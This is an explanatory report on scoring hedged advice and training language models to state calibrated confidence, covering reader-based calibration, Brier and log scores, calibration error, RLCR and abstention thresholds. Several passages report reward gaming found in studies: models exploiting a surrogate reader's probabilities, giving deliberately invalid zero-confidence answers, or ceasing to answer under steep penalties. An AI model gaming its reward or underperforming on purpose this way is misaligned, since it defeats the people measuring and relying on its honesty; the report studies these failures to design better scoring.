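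Part of the instability comes from differences in task difficulty. Across datasets, the model's internal confidence when it used a given phrase tended to rise with its accuracy, so "probably" reflected higher confidence in an easy quiz than in a hard one. Larger models were generally more stable across tasks, but they were no better at using different hedges for different levels of confidence.

For scoring advice, a worse problem than this method's instability is that it gives the adviser no reason to speak plainly. An adviser who says "almost certainly" whenever they are 60% sure is scored at 0.60, even though a listener who takes the phrase to mean 0.92 is misled. Human advisers would also have to supply numbers alongside their words so that someone could learn what they mean by each phrase, and a scorer who had those numbers could score them directly. Marker internal confidence is better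 suited to diagnosis, because it can show whether a model misleads people by using words in an unusual but consistent way or has no consistent usage at all.

### The forecast a reader makes

Band and colleagues avoid converting individual words. They ask what a reader would forecast after reading the whole answer.

Their set-up has four parts: a request, a model's written reply, a question the reader faces later, and the question's true answer. A reader function, f, takes the question and the reply and returns a probability for each possible answer. In the job example, the reply is the four-sentence text, and the question might be "Will the firm raise again within 18 months?" A reader who takes "probably" to mean 0.70 assigns 0.70 to yes and 0.30 to no.

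A model is linguistically calibrated for a particular reader if that reader's forecasts are calibrated. The strictest version of this definition covers the reader's probabilities for every possible answer at once. Band and colleagues measured a weaker version, which covers only the answer the reader thinks most likely. Even this version guarantees that a reader choosing between acting on an answer and saying "I don't know" can't do better, on average, than to take the forecast at face value.

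When a reader of the whole answer assigns the probabilities, nobody has to decide whether a closing remark such as "I'm only fairly sure of all this" applies to each claim or to all of them together, because the reader has already taken it into account. The same holds for two hedges in one sentence, which Duan and colleagues handle by averaging the hedges' table values. The drawback is that calibration then depends on the reader as well as the model, so the same advice can be well calibrated for lawyers and badly calibrated for their clients.

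The reward for the model is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the true answer:

reward = log f(question, text), taken at the true answer

If a reader puts the probability that the firm will raise another round at 0.70, the advising model's reward is log 0.70, or −0.36, if the firm does and log 0.30, or −1.20, if it doesn't. If the advice had left the reader 95% sure of a new round and none came, the reward would have been log 0.05, or −3.00. The reward applies a proper scoring rule to the reader's forecast, so the model scores better when its doubts are right and the reader understands them.

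#### Training with a surrogate reader

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, in two steps. The first step taught it to hedge. For each of 10,000 requests, they sampled eight replies and had Claude 2 summarize them in one paragraph, with confidence statements that reflected how often each claim appeared. They trained Llama 2 to imitate these summaries.

They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards whichever of its replies earn more reward. Paying people to read every reply would have cost too much, so they built a surrogate reader from two small models. One listed the possible answers a paragraph gave to a question, and the other assigned each answer a probability. They trained both on examples that Claude had read.

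Because the surrogate rated each answer separately, its probabilities didn't have to sum to 1, and that opened a loophole. Suppose two answers are equally likely. An honest text leads the surrogate to give each 0.5, for a reward of log 0.5, or −0.69. A text that somehow led it to give both 0.9 would earn −0.11 whichever was true. Band and colleagues closed the loophole with a penalty:

reward = log f − λ × |1 − sum of all the probabilities|

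With their setting of λ = 5, inflating the probabilities this way loses 5 × 0.8 = 4 points and gains less than 0.6. They proved that any λ above 1 makes the rule proper again, because inflating every probability by a factor Z gains log Z, which is never more than Z − 1. They also penalized the model for drifting far from its starting point, and picked the final version with Claude instead of the surrogate as the reader.

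#### Tests with simulated and human readers

In the main tests, the model wrote a paragraph about the subject of a quiz question, and a reader then answered the question from the paragraph alone, ignoring anything else they knew. The reader's forecast is therefore close to what this report calls a reader probability. Claude served as the simulated reader. Human crowdworkers read 1,008 sets of three paragraphs, one from each of three versions of the model.

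The table shows the reader's expected calibration error, where lower is better. The comparison model had the same starting point and was rewarded only for correct answers.

| Test | Rewarded for accuracy only | After imitating the summaries | After training with the surrogate reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| General trivia, simulated reader | 0.367 | 0.166 | 0.108 |
| General trivia, human readers | 0.404 | 0.163 | 0.116 |
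| Science exam questions, simulated reader | 0.439 | 0.313 | 0.213 |
| Biomedical questions, simulated reader | 0.620 | 0.389 | 0.342 |
| Biographies, claim by claim | 0.601 | 0.301 | 0.266 |

Accuracy on trivia was close to the comparison model's (64.7% against 63.3%, with the simulated reader). The training questions were all trivia, so the gains on science, medicine and biographies show that the training generalized to other subjects, though the errors there remained large.

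The first column makes the gains look bigger than they are. The accuracy-only model rarely hedged, and the simulated tests counted its confidence as 1 throughout, so its calibration error equals its error rate. Any sensible hedging would lower that error. (Crowdworkers almost always read these unhedged answers as at or near 1, which supports treating a claim without a hedge as certain.) The difference between the middle and last columns better measures the effect of training on a reader's forecasts, which cut the error by about a third on trivia.

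The human test also used readers who were more likely to agree with Claude than ordinary readers would be. Of 117 people who tried a qualifying example, 32 gave the expected reading. The 15 of them who did best in a longer test were chosen for the main task, and Band and colleagues later removed five whose readings had stopped agreeing with Claude's. They also told the readers to take the text literally. Even so, the remaining readers' confidence correlated with Claude's at only 0.63 on paragraphs from the final model. Human readers and Claude gave similar calibration errors, which is encouraging, but a panel filtered by agreement with Claude can't show much about how far people in general differ from it.

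Many of the model's hedges were percentages, such as "I estimate with 75% confidence", which are easy to read as probabilities. Band and colleagues said vaguer wording still needed work. More of the hedges in the biographies were words, and they had Claude convert these using the Wallsten list, so that test relied on a lookup table. They attributed part of the accuracy gain on biographies to the model making less precise claims.

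The definition doesn't depend on the Llama model, which is long out of date. LOVEC and CURE, the later work described above, also reward well-placed confidence, but they use numbers instead of words and so need no reader. Petridis and colleagues found that models and people mostly interpret single vague phrases alike, which makes simulated readers more plausible than they were in 2024. However, they tested the phrases in isolation. They also cite earlier work by Belem and colleagues, who found that models interpret the same hedge as stronger when they rate the attached claim as true, and that this bias was much larger in models than in people.

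Human readers can do the same job without a training loop. In the inferred probability method, for example, raters estimate the probability that a written forecast conveys. For the job advice, a scorer could show the reply to 20 people like the asker and have each give a probability for the claim about raising again. The scorer would use the average as the forecast and treat a wide spread as a warning that readers interpret the wording differently.

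### How reliably people code hedges

All of these methods need a person or program to recognize hedges and judge their strength. Recognizing them seems to be the easier task. Liu and Cohan used a language model to find hedges, and in 300 samples they checked by hand, it missed none and was right 97% of the time.

Judging strength is harder. For *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), Sadi, Tasin and colleagues put 142 factual questions to five models, both in full and with a key detail removed. Two of them coded the answers as hedged ("I think", "might"), qualified ("likely", "generally") or assertive ("definitely"). They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for luck:

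kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement between two coders, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On the 359 answers that both had coded, kappa was 0.498. If chance alone would have produced 60% agreement, they agreed on about 80% of answers. They then reread their definitions, coded the answers again, and reached a kappa of 1.0. The first figure better indicates what two people achieve working from a written rule, because both had already seen every answer by the second round.

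Their rule counted a flat statement as "qualified" by default, so "the firm will raise again" and "the firm will likely raise again" would get the same code. That was good enough to show that 75.3% of wrong answers carried no clear hedge, but it would be useless for converting hedges into probabilities.

Coders can also agree and both be wrong. The same two people had a kappa of 0.853 on whether answers were correct, yet both had marked as wrong many replies that only asked for the missing detail. Under their own rules, they should have counted those replies as declining to answer. A later check changed 247 labels.

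A scorer should have at least two coders independently assign probabilities to a sample of hedges, report how closely their numbers matched before they discussed them, and check some of the cases on which they agreed. If the coders can't settle whether a phrase means 0.5 or 0.7, scoring the advice both ways is more honest than arguing until one of them gives in.

### Gaming the conversion

An adviser who knows the conversion table can exploit differences between its values and what listeners understand. Duan and colleagues' table converts "absolutely certain" to 0.92, so an adviser who is 92% sure gets the best expected score by saying "absolutely certain", although few listeners would take those words to allow an 8% chance of error. The Brier score is still proper here, but it rewards advisers for choosing the phrase whose table value matches their belief, even if that phrase misleads listeners.

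One answer is to agree in advance on what the words mean. Advisers choose from a short list of phrases, each with a published number or range, and readers see the list next to the advice. According to Petridis and colleagues, medicine and intelligence work already have standard scales built on five expressions: "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely". "Possible" is a poor choice for such a list because people disagree about what it means. A scale also doesn't help readers who never see it, and it can't be used to interpret advice that was written without it.

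An adviser can also exploit a vague phrase by choosing its meaning after the outcome is known. Suppose they say there is "a real chance" that the firm will raise again. If it does, they can remind everyone that they saw it coming, and if it doesn't, they can point out that they only said "a chance". If the phrase can mean anything from 0.3 to 0.7, they can claim 0.7 when the firm raises and 0.3 when it doesn't. An adviser who knows nothing about the firm's prospects then gets a Brier score of 0.09 either way, which is better than the 0.25 they would get for honestly saying 50%.

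Recording a hedging word's probability before the outcome arrives, whether it comes from a table or from readers, prevents the adviser from changing the score by later explaining what they meant. Scoring the word as a distribution also discourages vague wording, because a word that could mean anything from 0.3 to 0.7 has a large variance, which worsens the adviser's score every time.

Writing for a simulated reader is the hardest trick to spot, because the adviser may be a model that found it by trial and error in training. Such a model would find faults like the one in the surrogate that gave two rival answers 0.9 each. Band and colleagues could fix that fault because they could see that the probabilities added up to more than 1. If a program converted a phrase to 0.9 but most people took it to mean 0.6, the arithmetic would show no error.

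A simulated reader can also give the adviser undeserved credit by drawing on information from outside the advice. If it already has the information that the firm has closed a new round, it will forecast well after reading almost anything, including a vague reply. Telling the reader to ignore that information may not be enough, because Belem and colleagues found that a model's beliefs affect how it reads a hedge. The scorer can measure the effect by asking the reader the same questions without the advice, and should credit the adviser only for the improvement that the advice brings. The final test should use readers that played no part in training, including people who were not selected for agreeing with the model.

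## Choosing a scoring rule

A scoring rule is a formula that turns the probability given to a claim, and whether the claim came true, into a score. The rule is proper if advisers can expect their best score by stating the probability they believe. Several reasonable-looking rules are not proper, and an adviser who knows the formula and wants to do well under it will drop their hedges, exaggerate them or say the same thing every time.

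### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Suppose an adviser believes that a claim has probability p of being true, and states the probability q. With probability p the claim is true and the Brier score is (1 − q)². Otherwise the score is q². On average, then, the adviser should expect

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q²

Adding and subtracting p² turns this into

expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

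The adviser's choice of q affects only the second term, a square that is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Stating the true belief therefore gives a lower expected score than any other report, so the rule is proper.

If an adviser believes the firm has a 0.70 chance of raising again, saying 0.70 gives an expected score of 0.21. Saying either 0.50 or 0.90 gives 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25, so the rule penalizes retreating to "maybe" as much as overstating confidence by the same amount.

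### What a misread word costs

The formula also shows how much conversion errors affect the score. If a speaker means 0.85 and the scorer's table converts their word to 0.70, their score worsens by an average of 0.15² = 0.0225 per claim. That is more than a third of the gap between the informed and uninformed advisers in the earlier example of 100 claims, who scored 0.15 and 0.21. This can happen even when the speaker's judgement is perfect, and the score alone doesn't show whether the error came from the table or the forecast.

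Having only a few words to choose from causes a much smaller loss. An adviser might have five phrases, which everyone reads as 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If they pick the closest phrase each time, they are never off by more than 0.1, so they never lose more than 0.01. If their beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average loss is about 0.003. Even with just two phrases, read as 0.25 and 0.75, the average loss is only about 0.021. A scorer therefore gains more from getting people to agree on what a few words mean than from adding more words.

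Some advisers may honestly think only that the chance is somewhere between 50% and 70%. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) shows that no fixed score can make the honest range the uniquely best report if the adviser knows nothing about how the listener will use it. One report may have a better expected score if the chance is 50% and another if it is 70%, and the adviser has no way to choose between them. The paper's solution is for the listener to announce several ways of reducing a range to a decision, such as taking the average or assuming the worst, and the chance of using each. The listener doesn't reveal which one will apply, because an adviser who knew could tailor the range to it. For everyday advice, it is simpler to score the midpoint and report the width beside it, although this doesn't reward the adviser for getting the width right.

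### The log score

The best-known alternative to the Brier score is the log score, which LOVEC and the surrogate-reader training both used as a reward. Written as a penalty, it is −ln q if the claim is true and −ln(1 − q) if it is false. The expected penalty is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

and its slope is zero only at q = p, so this rule is proper too. It differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats confident errors.

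| Stated probability of a false claim | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 3.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.999 | 1.00 | 6.91 |
| 1 | 1 | Infinite |

The Brier score penalizes a false claim made with 0.95 confidence nearly as much as one made with 0.999, although the implied odds are 19 to 1 for the first and 999 to 1 for the second. If the asker would quit a job without savings because of the second claim, the log score's harsher penalty for it seems right.

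But the log score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that happens. Duan and colleagues' table converts "impossible" to 0, so one mistaken "impossible" would make an adviser's average penalty infinite, however good their other claims were. Scorers avoid this by keeping probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Tan and colleagues, for instance, had their models state a whole number from 0 to 100, then added 0.5 and divided by 101, so that 0 became about 0.005 and 100 became about 0.995.

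The Brier score is the safer choice for hedges in words. The same table puts "certain" at 0.96 and "definite" at 0.99, a difference that is probably a poor guide to what a given speaker meant. The Brier penalty is 0.98 for a false "definite" and 0.92 for a false "certain". The log penalties are 4.6 and 3.2, so under the log score a small quirk in a survey could decide which adviser scores better.

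### Absolute error and extra penalties

Many people would score a forecast by how far off it was. If an adviser said 70% and the event happened, they were off by 30 points. The trouble is that the expected error for an adviser who believes p and says q is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + q(1 − 2p)

If an adviser believes a claim has a 0.70 probability of being true and reports a probability of q, the expected absolute error is 0.70 − 0.40q, which falls as q rises. Reporting 0.70 gives an expected error of 0.42, while reporting 1.0 gives 0.30. Scoring by absolute error would therefore train advisers to stop hedging, because they would minimize their expected error by calling a claim certain whenever they thought it more likely than not, and impossible whenever they thought it less likely than not.

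A different temptation is to punish overconfidence harder. Suppose a scorer doubles the Brier loss on false claims. The adviser's expected loss is now p(1 − q)² + 2(1 − p)q², which is lowest at

q = p / (2 − p)

If a scorer doubles the loss when an event doesn't happen, an adviser who believes the event has a probability of 0.70 does best by saying about 0.54. An adviser who believes 0.95 should say 0.90, and one who believes 0.50 should say 0.33. If the scorer multiplies the loss by five instead, the adviser who believes 0.70 should say 0.32, which tells the listener that an event the adviser considers likely is unlikely.

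The doubled penalty also makes the adviser's best report depend on how they word the claim. Someone who believes 0.70 that the firm will raise again also believes 0.30 that it won't. If the claim is "it will raise", their best report is 0.54. If the claim is "it won't raise", their best report is 0.18, which implies a 0.82 chance that it will.

A scorer can discourage overconfidence without giving the adviser a reason to misstate their confidence. Tan and colleagues prove that for any proper pair of rewards, when the adviser slightly raises a stated confidence of c, the extra reward if the claim is true and the extra loss if it is false must be in the ratio (1 − c) to c. At 0.70 the ratio is 3 to 7. The Brier score meets this condition, but doubling its score for only one of the two outcomes breaks it.

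One tested rule penalizes overconfidence much more heavily than underconfidence, while still giving advisers the highest expected reward for stating their true confidence. If c is the stated confidence, the reward is c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. An adviser who believes 0.70 does best by saying 0.70, and loses 0.130 in expected reward by saying 0.90 but only 0.047 by saying 0.50. Such a rule suits a setting like medicine, where false confidence does more harm than needless doubt.

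### Expected calibration error

Researchers report expected calibration error more often than any of these scores. The scorer sorts claims into bins by stated probability and computes

expected calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |share true in bin b − average stated probability in bin b|

where n_b is the number of claims in the bin and N the total. The result is easy to interpret. An error of 0.20 means that the adviser's probabilities are off by 20 points on average. A Brier score of 0.21 has no such plain meaning, since it could come from a poorly calibrated adviser or from a good one facing hard questions.

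Calibration error is a bad target, though, because an adviser can get the best possible score, zero, by giving every claim a probability equal to their average accuracy. The earlier adviser who gave all 100 claims a probability of 0.70 therefore ties with the more discerning one.

With a limited number of claims, the uninformative adviser can even score better than the informative one. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, give an example in which each event has a different probability between one third and two thirds. A forecaster who knows and reports every probability never gives the same number twice, so each forecast is alone in its bin. The share true in that bin is then 0 or 1, so the calibration error is at least one third. A forecaster who always says 0.5 has an error that shrinks towards zero as the events accumulate.

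Wider bins reduce the problem but don't remove it. An honest, perfectly informed adviser might make ten claims at 5%, ten at 15%, and so on up to 95%. With a bin for each group, chance alone would produce an average calibration error of about 0.10. An adviser who gave all 100 claims a probability of 50% would average about 0.03. The Brier score ranks them correctly, giving the informed adviser about 0.17 and the other 0.25.

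Hartline and colleagues prove that all previously known calibration measures have this fault. Under these measures, replacing every forecast with the forecaster's average never increases the measured error, whatever the outcomes. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) likewise warns that such a measure can give a better score to a less informative predictor merely because its probabilities are coarser.

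When outcomes arrive one at a time, an adviser can also offset past errors in its score by misstating its current uncertainty. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* notes that forecasters can lower their calibration error by taking earlier outcomes into account.

Suppose eight of an adviser's first ten claims at 70% came true. The adviser can bring that share closer to 70% by also giving 70% to claims they think are less likely than that. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) warns that the temptation to bias predictions in this way erodes trust in forecasters.

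Hartline and colleagues offer a replacement that uses two bins. The scorer splits the forecasts at a boundary between 0 and 1. In each bin, the scorer adds up the stated probabilities, subtracts the number of claims that came true, and squares the result. The measure is the sum of the two squares divided by the square of the total number of claims, averaged over all possible boundaries. Like the expected Brier score, its expected value splits into a part that is zero for honest forecasts and a part that the forecaster can't affect. An honest forecaster's expected score is therefore never worse than a dishonest one's.

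An adviser can also have a low calibration error only because its accuracy on the chosen questions happens to match its usual confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested a model trained only to give right answers, whose stated confidence was 85% to 100% on nearly everything. On a common-sense quiz it was right 91% of the time, so its calibration error was only 0.09. On SimpleQA it was right 12% of the time, and the error was 0.88. Its discrimination was 0.50 on both, no better than guessing. A scorer should report both calibration error and discrimination, on questions of varied difficulty, and rank advisers by a proper score.

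### Training a model to state its confidence

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, adapted the Brier score to the way a language model produces a number. The model answers a question and then states a whole percentage. Just before it does so, it assigns a probability to each of the 101 possible percentages. The training loss is the average Brier score over those possibilities:

loss = Σ wᵢ (y − i/100)²

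Here wᵢ is the model's probability of stating i%, and y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The expected Brier score for each percentage is a fixed amount plus the squared distance between that percentage and the true chance of being right. The expected loss is therefore lowest when the model puts all its probability on the percentage nearest the true chance.

Three small models were trained on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, a question set that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. Training took four minutes on four graphics processors. The table gives averages over HotpotQA and four other question sets.

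| Model | Calibration error before | After | Discrimination before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

The gains were uneven, and Qwen's error was still 0.42 on HotpotQA, the dataset it had trained on. A model gets the best expected score under a proper loss by reporting its true confidence, but training with that loss doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to do so.

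Li and colleagues also prompted the trained Llama model to express uncertainty in words, such as "I'm fairly certain, but there's a chance I could be mistaken", and used GPT-4o to convert these phrases to percentages. The average calibration error was 0.15, compared with 0.19 for the untrained model's words and 0.11 for the trained model's numbers. So training on numerical confidence also improved the calibration of verbal hedges somewhat, at least when a language model interpreted them.

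### Honest confidence in a useless claim

A proper scoring rule encourages an adviser to report its confidence in a given claim honestly, but not to choose a claim worth hearing. If a claim has probability p of being true, the lowest expected Brier score an adviser can get on it is p(1 − p), which is zero when the claim is certain to be true or certain to be false. An adviser can therefore improve its average score by padding an answer with easy claims, and a model can get a perfect score by giving wrong answers with zero confidence.

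When the Brier score was the only reward, Damani and colleagues saw accuracy collapse, as Tan and colleagues did. When Damani's group instead let the reward change only the part of the response that discussed and stated the confidence, accuracy stayed at 62% and the calibration error was 0.08.

Their main remedy is a separate reward for being right. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, and its reward is

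reward = y − (q − y)²

If the model's answer has a probability p of being right and the model reports p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence.

The size of the bonus matters. The table shows the expected reward for an honest model under four schemes, where higher is better.

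| Chance of being right | Brier only | Bonus of 1 and Brier | Bonus of 1 and double Brier | Bonus of 1 and log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last two columns, a model with a 0.3 chance of being right would score better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with confidence 0. All four schemes are proper, so each rewards honest confidence, but only the second always rewards effort. Damani and colleagues prove that the bonus must be at least as large as the biggest gap between the penalties for a true claim and a false one at the same stated confidence. That gap is at most 1 for the Brier score. It has no limit for the log score, so no bonus is large enough unless the scorer sets a minimum confidence above 0.

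#### How well RLCR worked

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had to answer with too little information. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence between 0 and 1. They trained a comparison model from the same starting point but rewarded it only for right answers.

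| Test | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Six other sets | Right answers only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other sets | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Calibration improved with almost no loss of accuracy. When asked who won an oceanography award in 2018, both models named the wrong person, but the comparison model gave its answer 100% confidence and the RLCR model gave its answer 25%. Most of the improvement came from the reward, since prompting the comparison model to analyse its uncertainty only lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34.

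An average error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. The RLCR model's confidences in competing answers to those questions also sometimes added up to more than 1. A separate model trained only to judge the comparison model's answers did nearly as well on HotpotQA, with an error of 0.07, but using it means running two models.

#### When the bonus is too small

Damani and colleagues tested the log version with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options, then could either predict the next draw or give an invalid answer with confidence 0. With the Brier reward, it was right 34.4% of the time. With the log reward, it gave the invalid answer almost every time, and its accuracy was zero. On HotpotQA, however, the log version reached 59.5% accuracy and showed no sign of giving invalid answers in this way.

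In their July 2026 comparison of reward functions, Tan and colleagues found the trick on ordinary questions too. They trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5 3B, on two sets of maths problems and two versions of HotpotQA, and tested two other small models on some of these. The table shows the Qwen model's accuracy on the HotpotQA version with missing paragraphs. Easy questions came with both relevant paragraphs, medium ones with one, and hard ones with neither.

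| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Bonus of 1 and Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Bonus of 1 and double Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Bonus of 1 and log | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Bonus of 1 and 0.19 × log | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |

The results closely match the theory. Doubling the Brier term makes giving up worthwhile on any question with less than an even chance of success, and the full log term does the same when the chance is below about 0.65. The small log term is safe because the lowest confidence the model could state was about 0.005. Accuracy fell most, in relative terms, on the harder questions, so a developer who tracked only average accuracy on a mostly easy test could miss the problem.

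The theory doesn't predict all of these results. On one set of maths problems, both flawed schemes drove accuracy to almost zero, but on the other, the doubled Brier term did no visible harm. The rule that discourages overconfidence should have been safe everywhere, yet it led to 33% accuracy on the easier problems in the first set, compared with 53% when only right answers were rewarded. Newer work mostly keeps the plain combination. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) extends RLCR-style training to models that reason about several possible answers. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning, but still pairs a right-or-wrong reward with the Brier score.

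### What the correctness reward needs

RLCR works on HotpotQA because the model doesn't choose the questions. An adviser who chooses which claims to make can collect the bonus for correctness by stating platitudes. Under RLCR's reward, "start-ups carry some risk", stated with a calibrated confidence of 0.99, earns 0.98 on average, while "the firm will raise again", stated with a calibrated confidence of 0.70, earns 0.49. The scorer still has to fix the questions in advance or give easy claims no weight.

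Computing the reward also requires a grade for each answer. Tan and colleagues caution that grading errors can affect a model's confidence, because a proper score applied to incorrect grades rewards the model for predicting the grader's mistakes. Their theory also assumes that every answer is entirely right or entirely wrong, so it doesn't cover advice that is partly right.

A scorer can't reward the recommendation to take the job for being correct, because no event settles whether it was. The scorer could reward the adviser when the asker likes or follows the recommendation, but that would reward persuasion whether or not the advice was sound.

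## Scoring an adviser that may decline to answer

An adviser who doesn't know the answer can decline to give one, but the Brier score doesn't cover that case. If a scorer leaves declined questions out of the average, an adviser can look good by answering only the easy ones. If the scorer counts declined questions as wrong, the adviser scores better by guessing.

### Error and coverage

Selective prediction means answering some questions and declining the rest. The scorer ranks an adviser's claims by confidence and accepts those above a threshold. Coverage is the share accepted, and selective risk is the share of accepted claims that are false. Plotting selective risk against coverage as the threshold falls gives the risk-coverage curve.

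Suppose a calibrated adviser holds five claims at 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50.

| Claims accepted | Coverage | Expected accuracy | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top one | 20% | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Top two | 40% | 0.925 | 0.075 |
| Top three | 60% | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Top four | 80% | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| All five | 100% | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The risk rises with coverage here because the adviser's confidence ranks the claims correctly. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) shows that a stricter threshold can't increase the risk if less confident claims are wrong at least as often as more confident ones. That condition, like discrimination, depends only on the order of the confidences, so an overconfident adviser could have the same curve.

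The area under the curve is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage. It is about 0.15 for these five claims, and lower is better. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that this measure gives far too much weight to confident errors. If only one of five claims is false and it ranks first in confidence, the error counts in every accepted group, including the group of one, and the area is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5)/5 = 0.46. Moving the false claim to second place nearly halves the area, to 0.26, and moving it to last place reduces the area to 0.04.

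Their repair divides the accepted errors by the number of all claims, accepted or not. The same single error then gives 0.20, 0.16 or 0.04. For a large set of claims with accuracy A and discrimination D, the repaired area is

(1 − D) × A × (1 − A) + (1 − A)²/2

The repaired area is half the chance that, of two claims drawn at random, either both are false or only one is false and it had the higher confidence. When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 ways of measuring an image classifier's confidence, using the repaired area changed the top three on five of six datasets. On one dataset, the old measure gave a better score to a method that was worse at both classifying images and ranking them by confidence, because of a few confident errors on ambiguous or mislabelled images. Verdicts on advice are often at least as doubtful as those labels, so the repaired area is the safer choice.

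### A penalty that sets the threshold

Neither area shows whether an adviser declines at the right moment. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the preprint of the study by Kalai and colleagues, proposes a rule that does. The scorer states a threshold t with the question. A right answer earns 1, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). An adviser whose answer has probability p of being right can expect

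p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t.

At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The preprint says 2 by mistake.) An adviser who is 95% sure that the firm has closed a seed round gains 0.80 on average by answering. An adviser who is 70% sure that the firm will raise another round loses 0.20 on average by answering and should decline. For the five claims above, answering only the top two gains an average of 0.28 per question, while answering all five loses an average of 0.08.

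Some exams have long used such penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues later described the rule as giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and t for declining. The best choices are the same, and the instruction is easier to follow. If declining earns 75% credit, an adviser should guess only when it is more than 75% sure.

Many schemes score a right answer +1, declining 0 and a wrong answer −1, which fixes the confidence threshold for answering at 0.5, as *TIAR* (2026) points out. That threshold might suit a choice of restaurant, but someone about to resign from a job would want more certainty. If the scorer doesn't state the threshold, an adviser has to guess how cautious to be, and the ranking of advisers depends partly on who guessed well.

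Stating the threshold doesn't ensure that a model applies it. Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models from late 2025 on SimpleQA. The models declined more often as the threshold rose, but all four scored below zero at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, so always declining would have scored higher. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), ten models hardly changed their behaviour as the stated penalty rose from 0.1 to 100 points. On a set of very hard questions, every model's score improved when the researchers themselves applied the correct threshold to its stated confidence, but all ten scores stayed below zero.

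The wording of a prompt can affect how often a model declines much more than the stated stakes do. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models. At a threshold of t = 0.75, an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of declined questions from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share by less than one percentage point. However, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that both the stated threshold and the model's own confidence influenced when Gemma 27B declined. Still, a high refusal rate is poor evidence of good judgement. It is safer for the scorer to collect a confidence for each answer and apply the threshold afterwards.

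An adviser that decides when to decline needs a reliable measure of its confidence, and a measure that works on one set of questions may not work on another. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a separate program to judge which of a model's answers to release. On trivia questions, the program released 30.9% of the answers, compared with 20.2% for a simpler filter, and 14.5% of the answers it released were wrong, compared with 23.0% for the filter. On a second question set, it still scored worse than always declining.

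A steep penalty for wrong answers can train a model to stop answering at all. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a small model got 70.1% of its answers to school maths problems right, so the break-even penalty was 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. At four times that penalty, answering scores better than declining only if accuracy is above 90%. The model's accuracy had reached about 80% when it stopped answering, within 80 training steps.

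### Averaging over thresholds

A scorer who collects probabilities doesn't have to choose a single threshold. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, in effect imagine the same answer going to many users, each with a different threshold t. A user accepts the answer if its stated confidence q is at least t and otherwise treats the question as declined. Wu and colleagues rescale the rewards to +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for declining, which leaves the break-even point at t. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

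- right answer: q + (q − q²) = 2q − q²
- wrong answer: −q + (q − q²) = −q²

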